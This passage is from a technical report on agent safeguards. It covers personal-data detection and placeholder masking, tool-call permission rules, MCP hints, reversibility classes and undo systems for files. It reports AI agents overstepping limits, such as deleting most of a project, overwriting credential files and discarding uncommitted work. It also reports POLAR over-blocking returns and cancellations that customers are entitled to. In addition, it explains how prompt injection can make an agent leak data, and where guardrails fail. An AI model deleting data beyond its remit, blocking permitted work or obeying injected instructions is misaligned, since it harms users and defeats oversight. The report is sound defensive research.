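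Some detectors look for both personal data and secrets. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model small enough to run on a laptop, has seven labels for personal data and one for secrets (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*).

### How a detector works

Presidio is a widely used open-source toolkit that Microsoft originally developed. It runs a set of recognisers over a text, as Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer* describes, and each one reports what type of data it has found, where, and with what score. Microsoft's *The Presidio-analyzer decision process* shows the log for a message in which Bart Simpson gives his name, a card number and a phone number:

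- A language model from the spaCy library tags "Bart Simpson" as a person, with a score of 0.85.
- The phone number, 425 8829090, matches a pattern for US numbers and scores 0.5. The word "phone" nearby raises the score to 0.85.
- The card number, 4095-2609-9393-4932, matches a loose pattern and scores only 0.3. It then passes a checksum, and the final score is 1.0.

The checksum is the Luhn check, which card companies build into their numbers. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. Here 4095 2609 9393 4932 becomes 8095 4609 9393 8962, whose digits add up to 90. The number passes because 90 is a multiple of 10.

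A card number's checksum fails if any single digit is changed, but about one random number in ten passes, so the checksum can't distinguish a card number from an order number that happens to pass. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, give the example of 4111 1111 1111 1111, which their detector should flag after "my credit card number is" but not after "your order number is".

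The check can also be too strict. The rule in Microsoft's *Credit card number* requires 14 to 19 digits that pass the Luhn checksum, so a customer who mistypes one digit of a 16-digit number reveals the other fifteen without triggering the rule. Hsu and Berlin's detector is meant to flag anything the text presents as a card number, valid or not, and leave the checksum to later software.

Trained models use the surrounding words to detect personal data, but they can miss it when the relevant words are far away. In one of OpenAI's tests of Privacy Filter, a user announces that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later. Privacy Filter missed the number more often when the two messages were further apart.

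A larger language model can also judge whether a personal detail matters to the request. *CAPID* (2026) reports that training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to do this raised its accuracy from 51% to 93% on the project's own test. This helps with a question like "I'm 34 and diabetic, can I take this?", where removing the mention of diabetes would make the answer useless or dangerous.

### Measured precision and recall

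Precision is the share of flagged items that are personal data, and recall is the share of personal data that the detector flags. Both depend heavily on the text being scanned. The Privacy Filter figures below come from OpenAI, and the Presidio figures come from *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026).

| Detector | Text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter | Synthetic text in several languages | 94% | 98% |
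| Privacy Filter | Simple sentences with a clue before the value, such as "my home landline number" | 95% | 86% |
| Privacy Filter | The value alone, with no clue | 82% | 58% |
| Privacy Filter | Program code, secrets only | 75% | 97% |
| Presidio | Maths tutoring chats | 25% | 75% |

Three-quarters of the items Presidio flagged in the tutoring chats were false alarms, because it labelled ordinary maths as identifiers. The row without clues matters for agents because tool results often contain bare values in a table or a database record.

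Privacy Filter does worse in tests by competitors. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), which introduces a rival detector, reports that Privacy Filter has 25–27% precision and 64–67% recall on legal and medical text. It reports 68–72% recall for its own model.

An average can also hide how often a tool misses the most sensitive items. *REDACT* (2026) found that Presidio caught 7% of these items, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio caught 2% of items that the text mentioned only in part.

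Personal data is hard to detect partly because datasets disagree about what counts as personal data. One widely used benchmark labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. Hsu and Berlin had GPT-5 Mini relabel that benchmark under stricter written definitions. Their detector's recall on social security numbers was 92% with the new labels and 24% with the old ones, although its output was identical.

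The detector was trained on labels made in the same way as the new ones, which favours it. Two other language models agreed with the new labels in about 70% of a sample of disputed cases, so the new labels are probably better, but this is far from certain. On card numbers, the detector performed best under both sets of labels. With thresholds that allowed false alarms in at most 0.1% of real chatbot conversations, it found 98% of card numbers under the new labels, while NVIDIA's larger detector found 69%.

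### From one item to a whole document

A recall of 95% sounds safe, but a single miss can expose someone. If a document contains 20 items and the detector finds each one independently with a probability of 0.95, the chance that it finds them all is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Almost two-thirds of such documents would still contain some personal data. At 99% recall, the detector would completely clear 82% of them, and clearing 95% would require recall of about 99.7%.

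Beskorovainyi's results are close to what this formula predicts. The UK test set had 1,000 synthetic contracts, letters, medical summaries and similar documents, with about 26 relevant items in each. The best existing tool, GLiNER Guard, found 95.4% of the identification numbers and 88.9% of the names, addresses and organisations. If errors were independent, about 88% of documents would still have contained at least part of an item. The actual figure was 83.5%, which suggests that the misses cluster slightly.

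The 58% at the start of this section is lower because it excludes most partly masked addresses and organisations, such as an address with only its postcode masked. Beskorovainyi also deliberately made about 40% of the documents messy, with typos and numbers written as words. In the clean documents, GLiNER Guard left a complete value visible 38% of the time.

Beskorovainyi's own engine, which adds rules to existing detectors, did so in only 0.2% of the UK documents. Once the engine finds a name or number, one rule masks it throughout the document. That should help with real documents too, but the 0.2% is probably optimistic because Beskorovainyi developed the engine on documents from the same generator.

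### Blocking, masking and replacing

Once a detector has found something, the harness has several options. Most of them exist in Presidio, as Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* describes.

| Method | What the model reads | Can the harness restore the value? |
|---|---|---|
| Block the message | Nothing | No, the task stops |
| Mask some characters | "My number is 03445****" | No |
| Replace with a type | "My number is `<PHONE_NUMBER>`" | Not reliably, if there are several numbers |
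| Replace with a numbered placeholder | "My number is `<PHONE_NUMBER_1>`" | Yes, from a saved table |
| Encrypt | A long string of random-looking characters | Yes, with the key |

Blocking suits data the task doesn't need, such as a patient's file pasted into a shop's chat. Masking works when a person only needs to recognise a value, for example by the last four digits of a card. When names are replaced with placeholders, numbering them keeps people distinct. If a message says that one person owes another money and both names become `<PERSON>`, the model can't tell who owes whom.

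Presidio's only built-in way to restore the original values is decryption, so numbered placeholders need a little extra code. tau-eval's *Source code for tau_eval.models.presidio* adapts a Presidio sample to number the placeholders by type and record which value each one replaced.

### One email address through an agent

Suppose the shop from earlier sections also has a tool named `send_email`, and a customer asks for a receipt.

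1. The customer writes "Send my receipt to anna.meyer@example.com". The harness finds the address, saves it in a table under `<EMAIL_1>` and puts the placeholder in the prompt.
2. The model reads "Send my receipt to `<EMAIL_1>`" and emits a call to `send_email` with `<EMAIL_1>` as the recipient.
3. The harness looks up which tools may receive an email address. `send_email` may, in its recipient field, so the harness inserts the real address and runs the call.
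4. The tool returns "Sent to anna.meyer@example.com". The harness swaps the placeholder back in before it adds the result to the prompt.
5. The model writes "I've sent your receipt to `<EMAIL_1>`", and the harness restores the address on the customer's screen.

If the model puts `<EMAIL_1>` into a web search, the search company receives only the placeholder. The rule in step 3 has to name the field as well as the tool. If it named only the tool, an attacker's hidden instruction could make the agent email the attacker with `<EMAIL_1>` in the body, and the harness would replace the placeholder with Anna's address.

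The table is now the most sensitive part of the system. *PromptGraph* (2026) keeps it on the user's side, and Beskorovainyi's engine encrypts it on the user's machine. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) also discards it when the session ends. That leaves less to steal, but an agent that waits overnight for approval would no longer have the address it needs to send the receipt.

Under the GDPR, data counts as pseudonymised only if whoever processes it keeps the information that would re-identify people separate and protected. Helbing notes that the text remains personal data for whoever holds the table, though it may be anonymous for a recipient who has no means of linking it to anyone. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the EU's member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. This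 is only their position for negotiations on a new law.

### When the model changes a placeholder

The scheme works only if the software can still recognise the placeholder in the model's output. Beskorovainyi had two models that run on a personal computer write a summary and a reply letter for each of 190 UK documents. One model altered 63 placeholders and the other altered 2. The engine accepts variations such as a missing bracket, and it restored all 65 altered placeholders. An existing tool, pii-guard, required its tags to match a strict format and lost almost every one that a model had altered.

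Names are harder to restore in languages where they change form. In Russian, the engine correctly restored only about 95% of name placeholders, and most of the errors were surnames in the wrong form, such as "Kharitony" for "Kharitonov".

The models also invented placeholders, usually for an organisation the document never named, and no table has an entry for these. Someone reading a letter will notice a stray `[ORG_2]`, but a tool call may run without anyone reading it. *PromptGraph* leaves an altered or invented placeholder unresolved rather than guess what it stands for. In an agent, the harness should also refuse the call and tell the model which placeholders exist, because a guess could send the receipt to the wrong person.

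Sometimes the model needs the real value. It can't tell from `<DATE_1>` whether a customer is over 18, or from `<EMAIL_1>` whether an address belongs to the company it claims to. The harness can run the check itself and give the model only the answer. *Veil-Then-Reveal* instead substitutes realistic values and shifts dates by a secret number of days. If the model calculates a deadline a week after the false date, the restored deadline falls a week after the real one. But a failed restoration is harder to spot, because a false email address looks like a real one and may belong to somebody.

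### Who needs to know

Whether an agent should share personal data depends on who receives it. Anna's agent may have to give her hospital appointment to the hospital's booking system, but if it moves a work meeting for her, it should tell her colleagues only that she can't come on Tuesday. A detector can't distinguish these cases from the text alone, because the appointment would be described in the same words in both.

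*PrivacySkills* (2026) traces this idea to Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the people involved, its purpose and the norms of the situation. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) turns the theory into a test for agents that use a wiki, team chats, email and a social network. The test checks whether the user may appropriately send each fact the agent shares to that recipient, through that channel, for that purpose. It separately checks whether the task needed the fact and whether the fact identifies somebody other than the user.

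The benchmark's tools can give an agent more data than it needs. For example, a search in one of the chat services returns whole messages along with their identifiers, so an agent reads the messages even when it only needs to find the conversation. The audit therefore assumes that anything a tool returned could leak, and it focuses on calls that write something, such as a post or an email.

*Capable but Careless* (2026) applies the same theory to agents that operate a computer. It uses invented workspaces and deliberately difficult scenarios, and it warns against reading its leak rates as estimates of harm to real users. It notes that its labels are judgements, which may differ between cultures and organisations. A company would have to write its own rules about who may know what before testing an agent against them.

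It is safer to limit the personal data an agent reads, because it can't pass on data it never received. This is an application of data minimisation, the requirement to collect, use and share only necessary personal data. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) explains why data minimisation is harder for agents than for ordinary software. A web form has fixed fields, but a plain-language request doesn't specify which data it requires, and a developer often has to grant access to tools before anyone knows which data will be needed.

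*Minim* (2026) tests a local filter that scores each item for how sensitive it is and how much the task needs it. The paper reports that, across 662 test cases, the filter let through about 12% of the items and cut leakage by 90% compared with showing the agent everything. However, the cutoff for removing an item is fixed, so when the task changes, the filter adapts less than the scores do.

### Facts that survive without names

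Removing names doesn't make a text anonymous. Suppose an agent summarises a complaint as "a nurse from Trier who is expecting twins wants a refund". A detector that looks for names, numbers and addresses will pass it. But if the shop has 10,000 customers, and one in 100 lives in Trier and one in 50 is a nurse, only about two customers are nurses from Trier, and the detail about twins is probably enough to identify which one complained.

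Summaries make this worse because a good summary keeps the unusual facts and drops the routine ones. The model may also reword everything, so a search for the original phrases finds nothing. The *Cordon* system instead tracks which data a text was derived from.

Language models can infer personal attributes from text that contains no explicit identifiers, as Staab and colleagues showed in work that Beskorovainyi's paper cites. Beskorovainyi's leak rates don't cover this problem because they count only literal values left in a document.

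A local model can rewrite a request before a remote model sees it, for example by changing "a nurse from Trier who is expecting twins" to "a customer". PAPILLON does this, and *CAMP* (2026) reports that it cut leakage from 100% to 7.5% without reducing the quality of the answers. *CAMP* deals with facts that accumulate over a conversation. Presidio checks each message alone, so it would treat the job, the town and the twins as harmless if the customer mentioned them in separate messages.

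## How does a system decide whether a tool call may run?

The harness checks each tool call against a set of rules, then runs it, refuses it or holds it for a person to review. In coding agents, the rules depend mostly on which tool the model chose, how it worded the command and which files are within reach. None of these reliably shows what the call will do, and about half of the 290 reports of agents misusing files involve a guardrail that failed. Some newer systems base the decision on whether the action can be undone. In one test, this approach caught attacks that a simpler rule missed. In another, it blocked returns and cancellations in an online shop, and five of the six agents did worse there.

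### Three controls in coding agents

A lecture at UT Austin reduces the problem to two questions about an agent: "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" Zhong and colleagues compared how six products handle this for files and found three kinds of control.

A policy on built-in tools covers the functions that the harness provides for reading, writing and searching files. Because the harness runs these functions, it has the exact path before each call and can apply a rule to it. In Claude Code, users can write rules that allow a call, deny it or ask for permission. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a general permission can't cancel a ban. Developers can also add a hook, a program they write that runs before the rules are checked. A hook can refuse a call, but if it approves one, the deny and ask rules still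 apply, according to Anthropic.

Agents need the shell, the program that runs typed commands, for anything their built-in tools can't do, such as building or testing software. A filter compares the text of each shell command with stored patterns. A match can allow the command, deny it or send it to the user.

A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses a command can reach, however the command is worded. The operating system enforces the limit while the command runs.

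| Product | Built-in tools, project files | Built-in tools, other files | Default filter rules | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask before writing | Ask | About 150 | Optional |
| Codex | Allow | Ask before reading, refuse writing | 120 | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask before writing | Refuse | 75 | Optional |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | None | On, with fallback |
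| VS Code Copilot | Ask before writing | Refuse | 122 | Optional |

The table shows the settings when the researchers examined the products. Some have since changed, and Claude Code, for example, now uses its guard model by default. But the makers agreed little on what to allow. Asked to edit a file outside the project, Cursor's built-in tool would go ahead, Claude Code's would ask for permission and Gemini's would refuse.

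### Where the three controls fall short

Zhong and colleagues found failures of these guardrails in 147 of the 290 reports. In 77 reports, the agent used the shell to reach something that a policy on built-in tools should have protected. The University of Vermont warns Claude Code users about this gap in a guide. The file tools and the shell can reach the same files, but a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other.

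Filters failed in 52 reports because they check the command's text and not its effect. Many different commands can delete the same file, so a list of forbidden commands is never complete. The same command can also do different things depending on its arguments and the files it finds, like the earlier build command that runs a hidden script. Adding rules doesn't solve this, though some makers have tried, and Copilot's filter has 5,600 lines of code.

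A sandbox limits what a command can affect, but in 41 reports it was a poor fit for the work, blocking test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. The harness then typically offers to run the failed command again without the sandbox, and users who see that offer often enough tend to turn the sandbox off. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can write to the project's folder by default. In one of the sandbox's two modes, they do so without a prompt, and commands that can't run in the sandbox go back to the ordinary permission rules. This arrangement protects the rest of the computer well, but not the work that the user has asked the agent to change.

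The study also lists rigid policies as a cause in 130 reports. Nobody can predict exactly which files a task will need, so a fixed policy is usually too loose or too strict. Agents with free access to a project have overwritten credential files and discarded uncommitted work. Strict policies cause harm less directly. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

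Zhong and colleagues instead attach rules to files and have the filesystem enforce them. Their system, YoloFS, gives each path one of five settings: allow, ask, ask before writing, read-only or deny. A folder's setting applies to everything in it unless a more specific rule overrides it. If a command touches a path marked "ask", the filesystem pauses the command and shows the user the path and the operation. The user can apply the answer once or make it a lasting rule. If nobody answers in time, the filesystem refuses the operation. The agent can't change the rules or answer for the user.

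The researchers tested this on 112 simple tasks, such as copying or deleting one file. With YoloFS, Claude Code needed user input 0.4 times per task and completed 99% of the tasks, compared with 0.9 times and 98% without it. Codex also needed user input 0.4 times per task and completed every task, so path rules are not the only way to reduce prompts. Their main advantage is that an answer such as "never read this key" applies to every command, including ones nobody anticipated. The rules cover only the filesystem, because a refund or an email has no path to attach a rule to.

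### What MCP tools declare about themselves

For tools that act on outside services, a harness has to rely on a description of what each tool does. The Model Context Protocol's schema defines four optional hints for this, as follows.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Value if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite something, rather than only add to it | True |
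| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside parties, as a web search does | True |

A harness that follows the defaults treats an unlabelled tool as destructive. According to Model Context Protocol, harnesses vary in how strictly they follow them.

Many tools carry no hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working servers and found that 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none, which left 58.8% of the 2,766 tools unlabelled. In the paper's hand-picked sample, only 41.5% were unlabelled. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) covered 98,291 tools and found that 65.8% had a value for the destructive hint. But most of those tools were also labelled read-only, which makes the destructive hint meaningless. The hint applied to only 12.9%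 of all tools, and 3.1% were labelled destructive.

MCP servers rarely compensate for missing hints with their own checks. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) estimates that about nine in ten destructive MCP tools have no server-side confirmation step. If the harness doesn't require confirmation either, the model's decision to call the tool is enough to run it.

Even complete and accurate hints would omit much of the information a harness needs. An email tool only adds a message, so its server can correctly label it non-destructive, but nobody can unsend the email. The hints also can't express that a cancellation incurs a fee, that an undo works only for 48 hours, or that only an administrator can perform it. And each hint describes a whole tool, although a database tool may be harmless or very damaging depending on its arguments.

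A tool's risk also depends on the other tools in the session. Searching a mailbox is fairly safe by itself. But if an agent can read private data, reads text from strangers and can send messages out, a prompt injection can make it send the data. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". By March 2026, five proposals for new hints were open, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity.

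### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi propose recording in advance, for each tool, what it would take to undo a successful call. Their scheme has five classes. The example tools manage a project's Git history or a small database.

| Class | What going back requires | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Run | `git_diff_staged` shows the changes waiting to go into the next saved version |
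| R1, restorable | The agent can write back a saved earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Run, then notify | `git_commit` saves a version |
| R2, compensable | A known action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | `create_table` adds a table to a database |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | `git_reset` clears the list of changes waiting to be saved |
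| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Never run without explicit permission | `write_query` changes data with a command the model writes |

Class `R3` also covers changes to access rights and credentials, however easy or hard they are to reverse. Deliberately sending something to an outsider is always `R4`, even if the sender can delete the stored copy.

The classes describe a call that works as intended, so they don't account for a broken tool. They also don't measure how serious the harm is. A compensable payment can still cause someone serious trouble, so a designer needs separate limits on potential harm.

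A program assigns the class to each call without consulting a model:

1. It looks up the tool's record. If there is none, the call is R4, unless a trusted server has supplied hints that the program can translate into a class.
2. It starts with the class for the worst thing the tool can do.
3. It compares the arguments with an ordered list of exceptions, and the first match sets the class. For example, a file-editing tool changes nothing when the model asks only for a preview, so that call can drop to R0.
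4. If no exception matches, or an argument is missing, the original class stands.
5. The harness applies its policy. In the published version, it asks a person about R2, R3 and R4, and leaves R0 and R1 to whatever rules the product already has.

Waghmare and Sufi advise that an exception should describe a narrow form known to be safe, rather than check that nothing looks dangerous. Database commands that start with `SELECT` normally only read data, but they can call functions that change it, so checking the first word isn't enough. Command filters have the same weakness. The safeguard is to ask the user by default, because a missing exception only leads to an extra prompt, while a missing ban can lead to the loss of a file.

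A company can lower a tool's class for its own system if it records a reason, such as saving a copy before every edit. The program then checks for confirmation that the copy exists, but it can't check that the copy is complete. A company can't use this exception for disclosures.

### Are the labels right?

The public registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers and labels 333 of them R0. The other 203 can change something, and 115 of those are R4, so a harness that follows the registry will often prompt for approval. The labels are still drafts, written with help from an AI.

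The program assigned the expected class in all 738 checks of its rules. Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected classes from those same rules, so the result shows only that the program follows them.

They also compared the labels with MCP's hints for the 481 tools whose hints they could verify, translating each set of hints into a class. Read-only tools became R0, and any other tools that deal with outside parties became R4. Of the rest, destructive tools became R3 and non-destructive ones R1. The resulting class differed from the registry's label for 118 tools, about a quarter. For 61 of these, the difference would change whether the harness asks. If it relied on the hints, it would skip 20 questions that the registry requires and add 41 that it doesn't. No combination of hints translates to R2, the class for compensable tools, so all 13 compensable tools in the comparison received a different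 class from the registry's.

That standard is itself uncertain. Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, and 75 of the ratings matched the registry. This was a weak check, since Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them. Even so, the pattern of disagreement is informative:

| Registry label | Tools rated | Same rating |
|---|---|---|
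| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The review mostly confirmed the classes at the two ends of the scale and rejected those in the middle. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only some of the others, so the 51% match understates agreement across the registry. Weighted by class size, agreement is about 74%. But the review moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools to a more severe class, which is a problem for the whole scheme because R1 is the class that lets an agent change things without asking first. Waghmare and Sufi's recovery experiments also found a case where the documented undo for `git_commit`, an R1 tool, doesn't restore everything.

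For now, the evidence supports using the classes only to identify tools that just read and tools that have effects that can't be undone, since people can probably agree on which those are. Whether an agent may use the other tools freely depends on details of the particular system, such as who can restore a record and who has already seen it.

### Would the classes stop an attack?

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ²-bench (a successor to τ-bench), and counted the tool calls that different policies would have paused for approval. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model. In 949 runs, an attacker had planted instructions in the data. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and in 29 of the 47 the researchers could identify the action that carried it out.

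| Policy | Attack actions held, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every call that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes with session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with web reads treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard is an extra rule that tracks what the agent has already done. Once the agent has read any data, the guard raises to R4 every call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. Fetching a web page counts as such a call because the request goes to somebody else's server and can carry information.

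The whole gain comes from that treatment of web pages. Without it, the policy holds 18 of the 29 actions, the same number as the rule about writing, so the five classes themselves added nothing to the number of attacks held. Recognising that a call labelled as a read can also disclose something made the difference, and a designer could add that to a much simpler policy.

The guard added a net nine requests across 1,209 runs. The increase came from AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, where requests in 21 harmless runs rose from 34 to 47, or 38%. In another AgentDojo setting, the guard made four fewer requests. On τ²-bench, which had no attacks, both policies made 1,819 requests. All 11 additional attack actions also came from the Slack workspace. An agent that browses the web all day would presumably see an increase closer to the one in Slack.

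Holding an action prevents it only if a person then refuses it. The guard triggered about 1.6 approval requests per harmless run, and people who approve that many may well approve a dangerous one too.

### Searching for a way back

A fixed class can't take account of the current state of the records. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead has a program look for a way to undo each proposed change before the agent makes it. A person first describes how the tools in a domain relate to each other. One tool may exactly reverse another, a change may be reversible while some condition holds, or one action may offset another at a cost. The person also marks tools that use up something irreplaceable or affect something outside the system, such as by sending an email.

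When the agent proposes a change, the program:

1. reads the current state from the database and from the calls the agent has already made;
2. takes the proposed calls in reverse order and looks for an undo step for each;
3. scores every step between 0 and 1;
4. gives the whole plan the score of its weakest step;
5. blocks the change if any call has no undo step or the plan scores below 0.80.

An exact or conditional undo scores *w*, the person's confidence in the description. An undo with some loss scores *w* × (1 − *L*), where *L* is the share lost. Irreplaceable losses and outside effects score 0.

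Suppose an airline agent wants to change a passenger's baggage and flight. These values are invented. The program can reverse the baggage change without loss, with a confidence of 0.99. It can book the old flight again with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 5%, so this step scores

0.9 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.855.

The plan's score is the lower of the two, 0.855, and the agent may go ahead. If rebooking lost 20%, the score would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the program would block both changes. It would also block them if the agent tried to email the passenger a voucher in the same step, because the email scores 0.

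If several plans pass, the program picks the one with the smallest total loss, the sum of (1 − score) × *L* over the steps. In the example, that is 0.145 × 0.05, or about 0.007. Both formulas have a weakness. The weakest-step rule ignores how losses add up, so with full confidence, a plan with ten steps that each lose 10% passes with a score of 0.9. The total-loss formula favours many small losses over one large one, because *L* affects both factors. With full confidence, three steps that each lose 10% add up to 0.03, while a single step that loses 20% counts as 0.04, so the program would choose the three-step plan even though it loses more.

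Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in three τ²-bench domains, making 150 attempts in each combination. The average score per task rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. These are the results for three of the models:

| Model | Airline, without → with POLAR | Online shop, without → with POLAR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.08 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
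| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.17 |

POLAR helped the four weaker agents on airline tasks and hurt the two strongest. On shop tasks, it most often blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which it treated as irreversible effects on the outside world. Customers are often entitled to these, and a person who writes "cancel my order and refund me" wants the effect to be final.

The airline gains may not come from the search. In a separate test with one small model, the researchers let the program use only exact reversals. No airline tool exactly reverses another, so the program blocked nearly every change. The average score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Blocking changes probably helps because the benchmark checks the final database, and a weak agent that changes nothing gets full marks whenever the right answer was to leave the booking alone. Nobody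 labelled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so it is unclear from this test how much damage POLAR prevented.

The threshold also matters a great deal. In another set of recorded decisions, 37% of the airline cases had a plan scoring at least 0.80, and all had one scoring at least 0.50.

Searching for a way to undo a tool call can show how serious a mistake would be, but not whether the call is a mistake. POLAR has a second mode that asks the user to confirm a call it can't undo, which suits a shop better than refusing the call. Kang and colleagues withheld the comparison with that mode because their archived results conflicted.

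## How can changes to files and running programs be undone?

Software can reverse a change to a file if it saved the old contents first, but the usual ways of saving them don't save everything. Git doesn't save files that a project tells it to ignore. The undo in Claude Code usually can't bring back files the agent deleted from the command line. Most methods also don't save what running programs hold in memory. Undoing a change can also destroy other people's work. When Waghmare and Sufi restored whole files to their state before an agent's edit, they erased every later edit by somebody else.

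### Saving the old state first

If an agent changes a timeout setting from 30 to 60 seconds, the settings file no longer shows the old value. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could write its own undo for such changes. Across 600 tasks, the model modified an agent's settings, tools and files, and wrote steps for saving and restoring the earlier state. The change worked in 478 tasks, but in 197 of those (41%) the undo failed when the researchers tried it from other starting states. A program given full information about the earlier state and a larger set of undo commands could reverse 191 of the 197, so most of these changes were recoverable in principle. Having the harness or the operating system save the old state is safer than relying on the agent's own plan for restoring it.

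| Method | What it saves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Version control, such as Git | Committed versions of a project's files | Ignored files, uncommitted work, files outside the project, program memory |
| A copy of a folder | Every file in the folder | Other folders, program memory |
| A snapshotting filesystem, such as ZFS or Btrfs | A chosen folder tree or a whole disk at one moment | Program memory, and which changes were the agent's |
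| A layered filesystem, such as OverlayFS | Changes, in a layer above the untouched originals | Program memory, and which command made each change |
| A virtual-machine snapshot | The memory of a whole simulated computer, and its disk if something saves that too | Anything outside that computer |

Ignored files often hold secrets or large amounts of data. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete, as happened in the September case with 48,218 lost files. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) built a repair task to show another gap, with part of the progress stored in a database outside the Git project. They stopped the work partway and had new agents continue from different saved copies. Agents given only Git's record of the changes finished in none of five attempts, while agents given a full snapshot of the machine finished in four.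 Graviet works for Daytona, which sells such snapshots. The database was a file, so a plain copy of the disk would also have included it.

Snapshotting filesystems are fast, but returning a whole disk to an earlier state also discards whatever the user did in the meantime. These filesystems also need their own disk format, so a user would have to move existing files first. A layered filesystem works with existing files, and discarding the top layer undoes a whole session. Undoing individual commands requires a new layer for each command. When Zhong and colleagues tried this with OverlayFS, opening files became slower as layers were added, and the system failed at about 50 layers.

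Tools designed for agents also fail to restore some things. *AgentRewind* (2026), for example, restores a project's files but not the Git history in its top folder, so if an agent makes a bad commit there and the user rewinds, the commit stays. It also doesn't restore empty folders or most file permissions.

### The undo built into coding agents

Claude Code copies a file before its own editing tools change it. Each user prompt creates a checkpoint, and the program keeps the copies for the latest 100 checkpoints in a session. By default, it deletes them after about 30 days. Users can rewind the files, the conversation or both.

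According to Anthropic's documentation, rewinding doesn't undo changes made by shell commands, and it usually doesn't undo edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts. It also generally doesn't undo the user's own edits or those from another session, and it skips files reached through links. According to a separate Anthropic guide, rewinding does restore a file changed by a shell command if the agent had already changed that file with an editing tool in the main conversation.

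Checkpoints miss changes made through the shell, which matters particularly for deletions. Claude Code had no built-in tool for deleting files when Zhong and colleagues examined it, so it would normally delete them through the shell. If the agent runs `rm notes.txt` on a file it has never edited, the checkpoint has no copy to restore.

GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line agent, saves the state of the whole workspace before each prompt, so rewinding also reverses changes made by shell commands. But GitHub warns that rewinding also reverts the user's own edits, deletes any files created since the snapshot and can't itself be undone. A user who writes a new file while the agent works could lose it by undoing the agent's last mistake.

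Google's *Checkpointing* describes a similar feature in Gemini CLI. It keeps snapshots in a second Git repository outside the project and also saves the conversation and the tool call that was about to run. The feature is off by default. Some agents combine two methods. OpenDev, the coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), logs each file's contents before an edit and uses Git snapshots to record changes the log misses.

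Rolling back to a checkpoint may not undo everything an agent changed. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, checkpoints include the contents of connected databases, but a rollback doesn't restore a database unless the user selects that option, and even then it covers only the development database. The live database, the kind a Replit user reported losing in July 2025, has a separate restore procedure. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* warns that checkpoints in its VS Code editor don't reverse completed terminal commands, network requests or deployments.

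Rewinding the conversation without also restoring the files can make things worse, because the agent no longer has a record of a mistake that still exists. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) examined 319 saved states in which an agent had stored a wrong value. Adding a note with the right value to the agent's record made recovery more likely. Editing the record so that the agent appeared to have stored the right value originally made recovery less likely, presumably because the agent then had no reason to fix anything.

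### How YoloFS holds changes back

YoloFS, the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built for agents, doesn't let an agent change the real files at all until the user agrees. It sits between the agent's commands and the disk, and it keeps three things:

- **Staged contents.** A separate folder holds the contents of every new or changed file, each under a number.
- **A map.** For each path the agent has affected, the map points to a staged file, to a file on the real disk or to nothing. Any path missing from the map leads to the real file as usual.
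- **A journal.** Whenever the map changes, YoloFS adds a line that records the new target and the previous one.

An agent might edit `main.c` and then run a cleanup script that is meant to remove only temporary files but also deletes the user's `notes.txt`.

| What happens | `main.c` points to | `notes.txt` points to | Added to the journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The session starts | The real file | The real file | Nothing |
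| The agent edits `main.c` | Staged file 1 | The real file | The change to `main.c`, then snapshot 1 |
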